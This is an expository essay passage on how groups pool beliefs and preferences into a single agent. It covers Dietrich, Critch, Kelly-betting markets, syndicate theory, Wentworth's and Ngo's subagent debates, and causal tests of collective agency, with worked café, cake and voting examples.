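Dietrich's theorem that Bayesian groups must pool beliefs logarithmically has a counterpart for preferences. It assumes similar conditions, including continuity and Bayesian updating, and also that the composite maximises expected utility and satisfies a minimal Pareto condition, which applies only when the members share all their beliefs. If the members' utilities stay fixed, the composite must combine those utilities linearly and pool beliefs logarithmically. With only two states, other rules also qualify, including linear pooling.

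The minimal Pareto condition is weaker than the restricted one because people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In one of Dietrich's examples, two people think leaving the European Union will harm the British economy. One believes the government's advisers predicted harm and trusts them, while the other believes the advisers denied it and thinks they are mistaken. The restricted condition applies to their agreed probability, but the minimal one does not, because the two disagree about the advisers.

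This composite has one set of weights for utilities and another for beliefs. For example, a firm could rely mainly on its analysts' forecasts while pursuing mainly its owners' aims. Lee and colleagues' model does not allow this, because each member has a single distribution and a single weight that cover both beliefs and values. In Dietrich's theorem, both sets of weights may depend on the members' utilities but not on their beliefs.

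The main drawback is that the composite ignores more of what its members want. Before the men learn about the weapons, both want to fight, but the composite refuses. Dietrich conjectures that restoring restricted Pareto, while keeping Bayesian updating and continuity, would make one member a dictator over beliefs.

The logarithmic pool also depends on how finely one describes the states. Dietrich replies that linear pooling is not fully robust to such changes in practice either. People who become aware of finer possibilities often revise their probabilities for the coarser ones too, so the group's beliefs would change under any pooling rule.

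Any condition that excuses the composite from following spurious agreements requires knowing what the members believe, since spurious agreements cannot be recognised otherwise. But choices reveal beliefs only on the assumption that utilities do not depend on the state. Dietrich notes that this problem could justify more caution about Pareto conditions. It could also justify returning to the full Pareto condition, if one thinks that choices are real and beliefs are only a way of describing them.

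### Letting the weights follow the predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and gives up the fixed weights. In the paper, two parties, such as two countries or a couple, share a machine that acts for them. They agree in advance on its policy, a rule for what to do after every possible series of observations. Critch calls a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties, each judging by its own beliefs.

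In the main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

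Critch and Russell prove in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) that a robot maximising a fixed-weight sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot give both of them 27. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. At the two boundaries the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but no way of breaking the tie gives both parties 27.

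The formula for the changing weights takes only a few steps. Because a policy can begin with a random choice between other policies, the pairs of expected utilities that the parties can achieve form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights, where each expectation uses that party's own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over possible observations o:

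Eⱼ[Uⱼ] = Σ Pⱼ(o) Eⱼ[Uⱼ | o].

The policy can choose a separate action for each observation. After seeing o, it should therefore choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

Rescaling this expression doesn't change the best action, so the new weights are w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o), each divided by their sum. This is Raiffa's formula for reweighting a linear pool, but here the weight also determines how much the party's utility counts. When the machine's actions can affect what it observes, Pⱼ(o) is party j's probability of the observations given the machine's past actions. If the parties have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the weights never change and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

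Suppose Ines and Tom will watch two Saturdays before choosing jazz or a quiz as the café's regular event. Ines still thinks each Saturday has an 80% chance of being busy, and Tom still thinks the chance is 50%. They start with equal weights. If the first Saturday is busy, Ines's weight rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25) = 0.62. If the second is quiet, multiplying her weight by 0.2 and Tom's by 0.5, then rescaling so they sum to 1, lowers hers to 0.39.

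| Two Saturdays | Ines's probability | Tom's probability | Ines's final weight | Regular event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both busy | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 | Jazz |
| One busy, one quiet | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.39 | Quiz |
| Both quiet | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.14 | Quiz |

Ines thinks this policy gives her a 64% chance of jazz, and Tom thinks it gives him a 75% chance of a quiz. Both prefer it to tossing a coin. Critch compares such policies to settling bets, because each party accepts less influence if it turns out to be wrong in exchange for more if it is right.

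Whether the result is still one agent depends on how it is described. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show that the policy is optimal for a single agent that is unsure about one hidden fact. In the café, the hidden fact is whether Ines is right about the customers and jazz is what matters, or Tom is right about them and the quiz is what matters. The weights are the agent's probabilities for these two cases, and it updates them by Bayes' rule.

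But neither owner believes in this hidden fact. Critch calls it a fiction that links what is true to what is worth pursuing, although both owners keep the two separate. Without the fiction, the composite has no single prior. If a prize for Ines depends on next Saturday's trade, the composite prefers to bet on a busy day because it uses Ines's probability of 80%. If the same prize is for Tom, it is indifferent between a busy day and a quiet one because it uses Tom's 50%. An observer inferring the composite's beliefs from its bets would therefore get different answers depending on who receives the prize.

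Critch's approach also allows the agreements that Gilboa and colleagues wanted to exclude. With equal weights, the original duel is worth +0.10 to the composite, so the composite fights. Dividing the cake by colour also fails the no-betting test, because no shared belief could lead both Alice and Bob to prefer it to half a cake each. Allowing that division seems harmless, since the loser gives up only some cake, but the duel is harder to accept even though the mathematics is the same.

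If Ines is right about the Saturdays, Tom's weight relative to hers typically falls by about 18% a week, to about 1 in 22,500 after a year. The café would then pursue almost nothing but Ines's aims, because she was better at predicting how busy it would be. Tom's own beliefs made the agreement look good to him at the start, but by the end he would have strong reason to break it. Critch and Russell recognise that the parties must be willing to keep the contract after its bets have been settled.

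Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only one party is Pareto optimal, and Critch notes that a real agreement must also give each party at least what it could get without one. The parties must know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Tom's estimate came from sales records that Ines had never seen, she should learn from his estimate before betting against it. Because the weights depend on the stated beliefs, the parties may also have an incentive to misreport them. A planner who sets the weights therefore needs honest reports, whereas in a market each member stakes its own wealth, which acts as a shifting weight.

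## Members who trade with one another

Members who disagree can also bet with one another. They buy and sell claims on future events with their own money, and the price at which supply meets demand serves as the group's probability. Nobody has to change their mind or report a belief to a planner.

A syndicate is a group whose members make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. They may differ in their probabilities and in their attitudes to risk. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) asked when such a group decides as a single person would, with a "surrogate" probability and utility function that describe the group's choices. Whether these surrogates exist depends mainly on the members' utility for money. Wilson had already found explicit formulae for a special case in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967).

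### Betting with logarithmic utility

Suppose Ines and Tom each have £100 and can bet on whether a football team will win its next match. Ines thinks the probability of a win is 0.8, and Tom thinks it is 0.4. A ticket that pays £1 if the team wins costs £p, and a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't costs £(1 − p). Ines and Tom have £200 between them whatever the result, so there is no aggregate risk. Each has logarithmic utility for wealth, takes the price as given and doesn't revise their probability after seeing it.

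A trader with wealth wᵢ and probability pᵢ chooses an amount a to have after a win and an amount b to have otherwise. The aim is to maximise

pᵢ log a + (1 − pᵢ) log b,

and the trader can afford any pair for which pa + (1 − p)b = wᵢ. At the best pair, an extra pound spent on either result adds the same expected utility, so

pᵢ/(pa) = (1 − pᵢ)/[(1 − p)b].

The amounts spent on the two results, pa and (1 − p)b, are therefore in the ratio of pᵢ to 1 − pᵢ. They add up to wᵢ, which gives

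a = wᵢpᵢ/p and b = wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p).

Bets only move money between the traders, so their wealth after a win must add up to what they had before. If we count total wealth as one, this means that the sum of wᵢpᵢ/p is one, and so

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

The price is the linear pool of the traders' probabilities, weighted by each trader's share of the wealth. Here it is 0.60. The same steps work for any number of outcomes if there is a ticket for each.

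| | Probability of a win | Wealth before | Wealth after a win | Wealth otherwise | Expected gain in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.8 | £100 | £133.33 | £50 | +0.092 |
| Tom | 0.4 | £100 | £66.67 | £150 | +0.081 |

Gamblers call this way of betting the Kelly criterion, which sets stakes to maximise the long-run growth of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the same price from the Kelly formula. Under that formula, Ines stakes half her money and Tom stakes a third of his.

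If the team wins, each trader's wealth is multiplied by pᵢ/p, which leaves Ines with two thirds of the total and Tom with one third. Bayes' rule would give the same weights to two hypotheses that started out equally likely. So would Raiffa's formula for the linear pool and Critch's for a shared machine, but here the payments set the weights and nobody has to calculate them.

### A composite that learns when its members don't

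In simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 Kelly bettors with random beliefs that never changed bet 150 times on an event with a true probability of one half. The price stayed very close to the event's frequency so far. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, wealth was spread across the beliefs in the same way that a Bayesian would spread probability across them after starting with no view about the event's probability and seeing the same 15 results.

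The price also does well when no trader is right. After any series of bets, a trader who started with share wᵢ of the wealth has share wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ), where L and Lᵢ are the total log losses (log scores with the sign reversed) of the price and of the trader. No share can exceed one, so L is at most Lᵢ + log(1/wᵢ). If Ines and Tom start with equal wealth, the price's total log loss is never more than 0.69 nats above that of the better of them, however many matches they bet on.

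But wealth earned on one question also gives a member more influence on other questions. Suppose Ines gives rain next week a probability of 0.2 and Tom gives it 0.7. The price of a ticket on rain falls from 0.45 before the match to 0.37 after a win, although neither owner thinks football affects the weather. This makes sense if being right about football is a sign of good judgement in general, but otherwise the composite has treated the result as evidence about rain when it isn't.

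Over a long period, the trader with the most accurate beliefs may end up with nearly all the wealth. The market selection hypothesis holds that this is why prices are accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* contrasts it with the view that prices are accurate because traders' opposite biases cancel out. If selection is the main cause, prices eventually reflect little more than the beliefs of the most accurate member, and the market is no longer much of a composite agent.

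### Why both traders expect to gain

Ines and Tom both expect to gain from trading, even though there are only two outcomes and the price is a linear pool. Measured by the welfare gap, however, Ines loses 0.277 and Tom loses 0.081 under the same pool.

The welfare gap applies when outcomes depend on the pool and members care about them directly. In the market, the owners cannot influence the match, and they care who wins only because of their bets. Each owner values those bets using their own probabilities. The earlier theorems excluded side bets, so they don't apply to this market.

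A log-utility trader's expected gain is

Σ Pᵢ(o) log [Pᵢ(o)/P(o)] = KL(Pᵢ‖P),

where P is the list of prices. This is positive for anyone who disagrees with the prices, and it grows with the disagreement. Near-copies who form a group have almost nothing to bet about, while two people with very different beliefs both expect a large profit.

Ines and Tom can't both be right about the team's chance. If it is 0.6, Ines's expected log wealth falls by 0.105 and Tom's by 0.081, because each has taken on risk with no advantage to offset it. Hers rises only if the true chance is above 0.71, and his only if it is below 0.50. The bets therefore fail the no-betting test, but they give each owner a reason to take part beforehand, which a fixed average of the owners' probabilities doesn't.

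Sensible people probably wouldn't bet like this. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a rational trader facing rational opponents should assume the price reflects at least as much information as their own opinion, and so should not bet. Many gamblers compromise by staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Staking a fraction λ is equivalent to full Kelly betting with the belief λpᵢ + (1 − λ)p, which gives some weight to the market price. When all 100 simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating, and it resembled a frequency in which each result counts 4% less with every round that passes.

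### Constant risk aversion and the logarithmic pool

*Representing Aggregate Belief Through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (Pennock and Wellman, 1997) studies traders whose utility for an amount of money y is −exp(−cy), where c measures a trader's risk aversion and 1/c is the trader's risk tolerance. Such a trader takes the same risks whether rich or poor.

The best number of tickets to buy at price p is

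xᵢ = (1/cᵢ) {log [pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] − log [p/(1 − p)]}.

Each trader buys an amount xᵢ proportional to their log odds minus the market's, and a negative xᵢ means they sell. Purchases and sales must cancel, so the xᵢ add up to zero. The price's log odds are therefore the average of the traders' log odds, weighted by risk tolerance, which is the logarithmic pool. If Ines and Tom have equal risk tolerance, the odds are √(4 × 0.67) = 1.63 and the price is 0.62, slightly above the linear pool's 0.60.

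Pennock and Wellman see this as an answer to an old complaint about pooling, that nobody can say what it means for one expert to have twice the weight of another. In this market, it means one trader is willing to take twice the risk. But risk tolerance may be a poor basis for weighting, since a reckless trader may know very little.

The weights also stay the same after each bet, because the formula doesn't include the trader's wealth. The composite still learns from shared evidence if its members do, but members who predict well don't gain influence, as they would in the log-utility market.

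Pennock and Wellman also show that, in a market for one ticket, the traders together behave like a single "super-agent" whose belief is the market price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. Suppose Ines and Tom each have a risk tolerance of £100, and an outsider offers to trade any number of tickets at 0.50. Ines buys 139 and Tom sells 41, so the outsider sells a net 98. One person with a belief of 0.62 and a risk tolerance of £200 would also buy 98. The pair could therefore join a larger market as if they were a single trader.

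### When the group has no single belief

Economists define risk tolerance as −u′/u″, the slope of the utility function divided by the rate at which the slope falls. It equals a person's wealth if their utility is logarithmic, and it is constant if their utility is exponential. Gollier (2003), in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, assumes that members share risks efficiently and shows that the beliefs of the more risk-tolerant members then count for more. If changes in total wealth alter the members' relative risk tolerance, they also alter the group's beliefs. The group's beliefs are independent of its wealth, whatever its members believe, only if every member's risk tolerance is a linear function of their wealth with the same slope. This condition is met if all members have logarithmic utility, where the slope is one, or if all have exponential utility, where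 it is zero.

This condition fails if Ines has logarithmic utility and Tom's utility is twice the square root of his wealth, in thousands of pounds, because his risk tolerance then rises twice as fast with wealth as hers. Suppose they agree to share everything so as to maximise the sum of their expected utilities. They act towards outsiders as if the team's chance were 0.58 when they have £1,000 between them, and as if it were 0.42 when they have £100,000. If they could trade a few tickets at 0.50, they would buy in the first case and sell in the second, although neither person's beliefs depend on money. One could instead give the group a state-dependent utility, but that raises Mongin's objection again.

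Wilson had concluded that a group with differing beliefs acts as one person if and only if, in any given state of the world, each member's share is a linear function of the group's payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary.

The counterexample in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (1981), an earlier draft by the same authors, has three members, who in the café would be Ines, Tom and Noor. Ines and Tom both have logarithmic utility and equal weight, so they act as one person with a belief of 0.6. Noor has the square-root utility and also believes 0.6. Members with the same beliefs can always act as one, so Noor can join the pair whatever her attitude to risk. The three then act as one person with a belief of 0.6, although their shares are not linear in the total.

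The order in which members join matters, however. Tom and Noor can't form a syndicate on their own because they have different beliefs and different kinds of utility. All three would make a syndicate once Ines joined, but before then Tom and Noor could not describe themselves to her with one probability and one utility function. Amershi and Stoeckenius show that shares must be linear only if every subgroup can also act as a single agent. A group of traders can therefore look like a single agent from outside even if some of its subgroups do not. In a logarithmic pool, by contrast, any subgroup can be replaced by its own pool.

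### What prices leave out

Even with the right utility functions, the price is not a plain average of beliefs when there is aggregate risk. Suppose Ines and Tom have logarithmic utility and each own half of a business worth £200 if the team wins and £100 if it doesn't. Both would have less money after a defeat, so both want to insure against one. The price of a ticket on a win falls to 0.43, although the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs is still 0.60. An observer who read the price as a probability would wrongly think the group expected a defeat.

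Some outcomes may also have no market price. In *Aggregation of Heterogenous Beliefs and Asset Pricing in Complete Financial Markets*, Calvet, Grandmont and Lemaire construct a single "market probability" that would lead to the same prices if every investor held it. They assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. If Ines and Tom can bet on football but not on whether their landlord will sell the building, trade can't bring their valuations of that risk together. An outsider who offered each of them a small bet on the sale would find two different probabilities.

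Complete markets also need a great many tickets, since even ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. Leaving out the connections between questions that every trader considers independent would reduce the number of tickets. But *Graphical Models for Groups* finds that this allows efficient risk sharing only in fairly restrictive cases, because traders who consider two events independent may stop treating them as independent once they hold bets.

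The assumption that traders take prices as given is also strong for a small group. Ines buys much of what Tom sells, so she could get a better price by asking for fewer tickets. The price would then no longer be the exact pool of their beliefs. A firm with thousands of shareholders fits the assumption much better than a person with two or three competing drives.

Asking members for their beliefs has a similar problem. Suppose a planner averages the owners' reports with equal weights, and each owner wants the average to have the best expected log score by their own beliefs. Ines wants an average of 0.8 and Tom wants 0.4, so she reports 1, he reports 0, and the planner announces 0.5. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) proves that this game has the same equilibrium as a parimutuel market in which bettors have equal budgets and care only about their expected winnings. In a parimutuel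 market, the system used at racecourses, winners divide the whole pool of stakes in proportion to their bets.

Eisenberg and Gale proposed the parimutuel method for combining beliefs in 1959 and noticed that it gives strange results. When two bettors have equal budgets, the one whose probabilities are closer to uniform can set the price. If Tom gave an event a probability of 0.6, the price would be 0.6 whether Ines gave it 0.7 or 0.99. Pennock and Wellman attribute this to the arbitrary budgets, and rely on risk aversion to limit the bets.

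### Must a market have a utility function?

The results so far concern a market's beliefs, but John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, asked about its preferences. According to *coherence theorems*, roughly, a system that does not maximise some utility function either wastes resources or can be exploited. Financial markets are hard to exploit, so it seems that they should maximise a utility function.

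In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that an agent can avoid being exploited through trades without having a utility function, because its preferences can be incomplete. For example, someone might refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one and also refuse the reverse swap. No utility function over pizzas describes this, since even indifference would allow a swap. Yet nobody can make money from this person by offering a series of trades. Two subagents with opposite tastes, each able to veto a trade, would behave the same way.

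A market has the same structure, since people trade only when both sides agree. The final allocation depends on who owned what at the start, and the market won't necessarily move from one efficient allocation to another. Wentworth concluded that a market of utility maximisers can't be exploited, even though the market itself is not a utility maximiser.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* contains the main objection, that a system with such preferences passes up free gains. Suppose Ines and Tom each have a veto over changes to the café and can't pay each other. Every month brings a proposal from which one owner gains 3 and the other loses 1, and a coin toss determines who gains. The owner who would lose vetoes it every time. If they sign a contract in advance to accept every proposal, each expects to gain 1 a month. The café then acts as if it maximised the sum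 of their utilities.

Wentworth later accepted much of this. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that the original argument ignored contracts, and that members who can make contracts have a reason to fill the gaps in their joint preferences. The outcome is close to Harsanyi's weighted sum, but it follows from the members' self-interest instead of a Pareto axiom.

The dispute has continued because Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that willingly shut down relies on incomplete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems against the claim that agents with such preferences must follow strictly dominated strategies. The café example doesn't settle the dispute, because it works only if the owners can foresee the proposals and bind themselves by contract. If the contract can't be enforced, the owner who would lose this month has good reason to veto again.

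### Ngo's coalitional agency

In March 2025, Richard Ngo set out a theory called coalitional agency, which centers on the difficulty of keeping such agreements. In this theory, an agent consists of subagents that both compete and cooperate, each a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals.

Ngo argues against treating a coalition as a single expected-utility maximiser. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get. A maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to Alice, gives it all to Bob, or doesn't care how it is divided. In the last case, even a tiny bribe could decide the division. Alice and Bob may want the coalition to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities gives fairness no value. They could toss a coin for control, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement. They also have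 to tell each other their utilities, and either could lie.

Ngo therefore thinks that subagents would bargain over a procedure for making decisions, one that also works for problems they haven't foreseen. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following it honestly. The familiar example is "I cut, you choose". Ngo suggests a different mechanism for each part of agency:

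- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** Subagents can specialise in the questions they know most about, and they profit by correcting any inconsistency between prices.
- **Auctions for actions.** A complex plan fails unless one subagent can control all its steps. Subagents therefore bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the resulting reward, so they have no reason to bid more than they expect the plan to earn.
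- **Voting for values.** No future event shows which values were right, so there is nothing to settle a bet on them. Ngo favours drawing one ballot at random, with each subagent's chance set by its share of the votes.

The market's prices are then the agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote represents its goals. Ngo conjectures that idealised utility maximisers bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something like this, and cites Critch's shifting weights as evidence for the market part. The conjecture is unproven, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

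When subagents share their beliefs, the mergers that reach the Pareto frontier (the set of Pareto-optimal results) are exactly those that produce a utility maximiser, sometimes chosen by a coin toss. Critch's result shows that a maximiser with fixed weights can miss the frontier if the subagents' beliefs differ. One reader objected that any sensible merger should reach the frontier and so produce a utility maximiser, but this argument assumes shared beliefs.

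Another reader thought that Alice and Bob should simply agree to give the cake to whichever of them is cheaper to supply, since each would expect more cake that way. Ngo replied that both would then exaggerate how cheap they were to supply, and that whoever learned they would get no more cake would want to leave. (In the exchange itself, Ngo wrote of overstating the difficulty, but under this rule the lie that pays is the opposite one.)

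A different critic questioned whether agents need subagents at all, arguing that a chess program with a fixed way of scoring positions plays well without them. Ngo accepts that the division into subagents stops at very simple ones, such as a routine for picking up a cup, and that coalitions would come to resemble ideal planners as they approached perfect play. On his view, the theory is about agents that are still forming new concepts and can't consider everything.

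The same critic argued that a bargaining coalition is unstable because its subagents might pick a leader at random and let it maximise its own utility from then on. Ngo answered that this arrangement is very far from the Pareto frontier. Coalitions can collapse this way, as democracies can fall into dictatorship, but Ngo expects coalitions that collapse to lose out to those that don't.

The loss from picking a leader at random depends on what the members want. If Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to its size, a coin toss for the whole cake is worth as much to each as a guaranteed half, so nothing is lost. In Critch's version, a whole cake is worth 30 and half is worth 20, so the toss is worth only 15 to each and they would do better to share.

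Ngo's voting rule does not secure that gain by itself. With equal votes and a ballot drawn at random, Alice and Bob each get 20 if both vote to halve the cake. But if Bob does so and Alice votes to have it all, she expects (30 + 20)/2 = 25. Bob has the same incentive, and if both vote for the whole cake, each is back to expecting 15. Because the rule rewards honest voting, it also rewards breaking a deal to vote for a compromise.

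In the earlier post *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what could make such deals binding inside one agent, where no court enforces them. Ngo suggests that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This gives subagents that will meet again a motive to keep their word, though the motive is weaker for a subagent that expects to lose its influence soon.

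## Judging from outside whether a group is one agent

Whether subagents keep their deals depends on what each has to gain, and an outsider often can't find that out. Someone dealing with a foreign government can't list its members' probabilities, but can still try to predict what the government will do. Under the predictive criterion, a group is one agent if treating it as something with beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour well, whether or not its members gain.

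The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses what the system is designed to do. The intentional stance uses the beliefs and desires that a rational agent would have in its place. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* looks for systems where the intentional stance is useful for both the whole and its parts. A corporation qualifies, because people can often predict it from its strategy and its view of the market. A random crowd probably doesn't, since it is easier to predict person by person.

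*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises a similar account by the philosopher Christian List. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List argues that we can make sense of some collectives' behaviour only by treating them as goal-directed.

### A causal version of the test

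Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) state the criterion mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They worry that several simple AI systems could accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has, but their definitions apply to any group.

Their models have two layers. Object variables record what happens, such as an action or a reward. Each object variable has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that determines its value. For a decision, this rule is the decision-maker's policy. An intervention changes a mechanism, for example by making a reward rarer, and policies may then change in response.

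A policy belongs to an agent with a given utility function if it is always a rational response to the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, which means maximising expected utility given everything else. Any behaviour is a best response if the utility function is constant, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. But a policy that varies for any reason still passes this test with a constant utility function, so an observer should also require a utility function that predicts how the policy varies.

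A group is then a collective agent if one decision-maker can replace it in a simpler model that still gives the right answers. The observer chooses which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, a translation τ for their values and a translation ω for interventions. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)),

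where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. Intervening and then simplifying must give the same probabilities as simplifying and then intervening. If the detailed model has several equilibria, the two sets of possible distributions must match. The abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simpler model also has a counterpart in the detailed one.

The main example is an actor-critic algorithm, a common design for learning by trial and error. The critic aims only to predict the reward from each action accurately, and the actor aims only for the highest prediction, so neither aims for the reward itself.

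Suppose a reward follows with probability 0.2 in a bad state and 0.9 in a good state. Action A leads to the good state with probability 0.3, and action B does so with probability 0.6. The critic's best predictions are

- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for A;
- 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62 for B.

The actor therefore chooses B. In the simpler model, which has no critic, a single agent maximises expected reward directly. It compares the same two numbers and also chooses B. If an intervention raises A's chance of reaching the good state to 0.8, the critic's prediction for A rises to 0.76, and both the actor and the single agent switch to A.

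The same reasoning works for any probabilities, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simpler model is a strong abstraction. Earlier work applied a standard test and found that neither the actor nor the critic had an incentive to influence the state, although the system as a whole clearly seems to have one. The new result solves this puzzle, because the incentive appears only in the model of the whole system.

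The abstraction does not cover interventions on the critic, which has no counterpart in the simpler model. If someone fixed the critic's predictions at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the actor would choose A even if A never brought a reward. The pair acts as one reward-maximiser only while nobody tampers with the critic.

### Ruling out a group agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot form a non-trivial agent. The theorem assumes a strong abstraction and two further conditions:

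- the members' policies are fixed, so they stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms;
- the simpler model never merges different values of the variables that feed directly into the group's decision.

The proof compares any two settings of the simpler model's other mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, some intervention on the detailed model produces each setting. The members respond to their inputs in the same way under both interventions, and the translation keeps those inputs distinct. The group's policy is therefore the same in both settings, so the group is not a non-trivial agent.

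The condition about merging is necessary. Suppose a kiosk always puts out umbrellas in rain and never in snow, but an observer records both as "bad weather". If the winters turn from wet to snowy, the kiosk will seem to have changed its policy for bad weather, even though its rule is the same.

Oddly, the definition also implies that a system with a fixed rule for choosing its actions, such as a finished chess program, is a non-trivial agent only if the model includes the training that would have produced a different rule for a different game.

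### Countries under three voting rules

Real groups rarely fit a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how well one fits. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its pollution level q, and a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where Q is total world pollution and a, b and d vary between citizens. Interventions lower the citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might.

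The simpler model treats each country as one agent with utility Aq − Bq² − DQ². Setting the derivative to zero gives the country's best response,

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

A neural network learns from 1,000 simulated interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences change each country's A/B. The table shows its error on 500 new interventions, summed over the countries and averaged over the interventions. The baseline always predicts that pollution levels stay the same as before the intervention.

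| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, payments make honest reporting their best choice, and the country maximises the sum of the reported utilities. That sum has the same form as the country's utility, so the one-agent model is exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the network's training.

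Under random dictatorship, each country follows the choice of one of its citizens, drawn by lot. If three citizens want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 9, the best single forecast is 2, which has an average absolute error of 2.67. But once the lottery has picked the dictators, each country behaves exactly like one agent. The model fails because it has no information about whose utility the country will follow.

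The linear pool, which is equivalent to random dictatorship, also failed the test of strict unanimity. It failed that test because its members disagree and so lose on average, whereas the prediction fails because the group's aims change with each draw.

The good result for median voting is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network takes every citizen's preferences as input and can give each country any value of A/B. Whatever the pollution levels are, setting A/B to 2q + 2(D/B)Q makes the one-agent model reproduce them exactly. A good enough network could therefore fit any deterministic rule, even one under which each country followed the wishes of its neighbour's citizens. A stricter test would let a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule would pass that test, because under it each country's A/B is the sum of its own values of a divided by the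 sum of its own values of b.

### Fitting one agent to a group's behaviour

In active inference, an agent has a generative model, which represents how hidden states of the world produce its observations and which observations it prefers. It also has a boundary, called a Markov blanket, made up of the sensory and active states through which the agent's inside and outside affect each other. Some theorists hold that a group with its own Markov blanket is also an active inference agent. If so, the group should have its own generative model, which researchers could try to infer from its behaviour.

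In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) tried this on simulated groups choosing between three slot-machine arms. One arm gave the generally preferred result 80% of the time, and the other two each gave it 20% of the time. A sensory agent passed each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, which already knew these probabilities and voted for an arm. An active agent then chose each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes.

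Waade and colleagues fitted the model of a single agent to the group's observations and choices. They estimated one parameter, the action precision α, which measures how reliably an agent chooses the action it considers best. On simulated single agents, the method recovered α well between 0 and 1. Above 1, behaviour was so close to deterministic that different values looked alike. Four experiments with groups gave these results:

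- When all the internal agents had the same α, the group had that α too.
- When their values of α varied, the group's α rose with their average, but less than proportionally.
- When the active agent always chose the arm with the most votes, the group's α rose much faster than the members', especially in large groups.
- When the internal agents wanted different results, the group's α was much lower than theirs.

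Choosing an arm in proportion to the votes amounts to linear pooling of the members' action probabilities, which helps explain the second result. Suppose two members agree that the best arm scores 5 points more than each of the others, and each chooses by softmax after multiplying the scores by α. The member with α = 0.2 chooses the best arm 58% of the time, and the member with α = 0.8 chooses it 96% of the time. The linear pool chooses it 77% of the time, like a single agent with α = 0.38. The logarithmic pool would choose exactly like an agent with the members' average α of 0.5, because averaging the log-probabilities also averages the values of α.

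The fourth result shows that a group of decisive members with conflicting aims looks like one indecisive agent. Waade and colleagues note that an agent with no preferences would also behave like one with a very low α, so the method can't distinguish these cases from behaviour alone.

They also fixed the group's boundary in advance and didn't compare the one-agent model with any rival. Their procedure can estimate which agent a group most resembles, assuming it resembles one. The predictive criterion also requires evidence that the one-agent model does better than the alternatives.

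### Kulveit's three requirements

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit sets three requirements for a theory of agents made of agents. Wholes and parts must be objects of the same type, the theory must be expressive enough for real situations, and its objects must represent something like intention. The logarithmic pool meets the first requirement, partly meets the second, and meets the third only if we already know we are looking at an agent.

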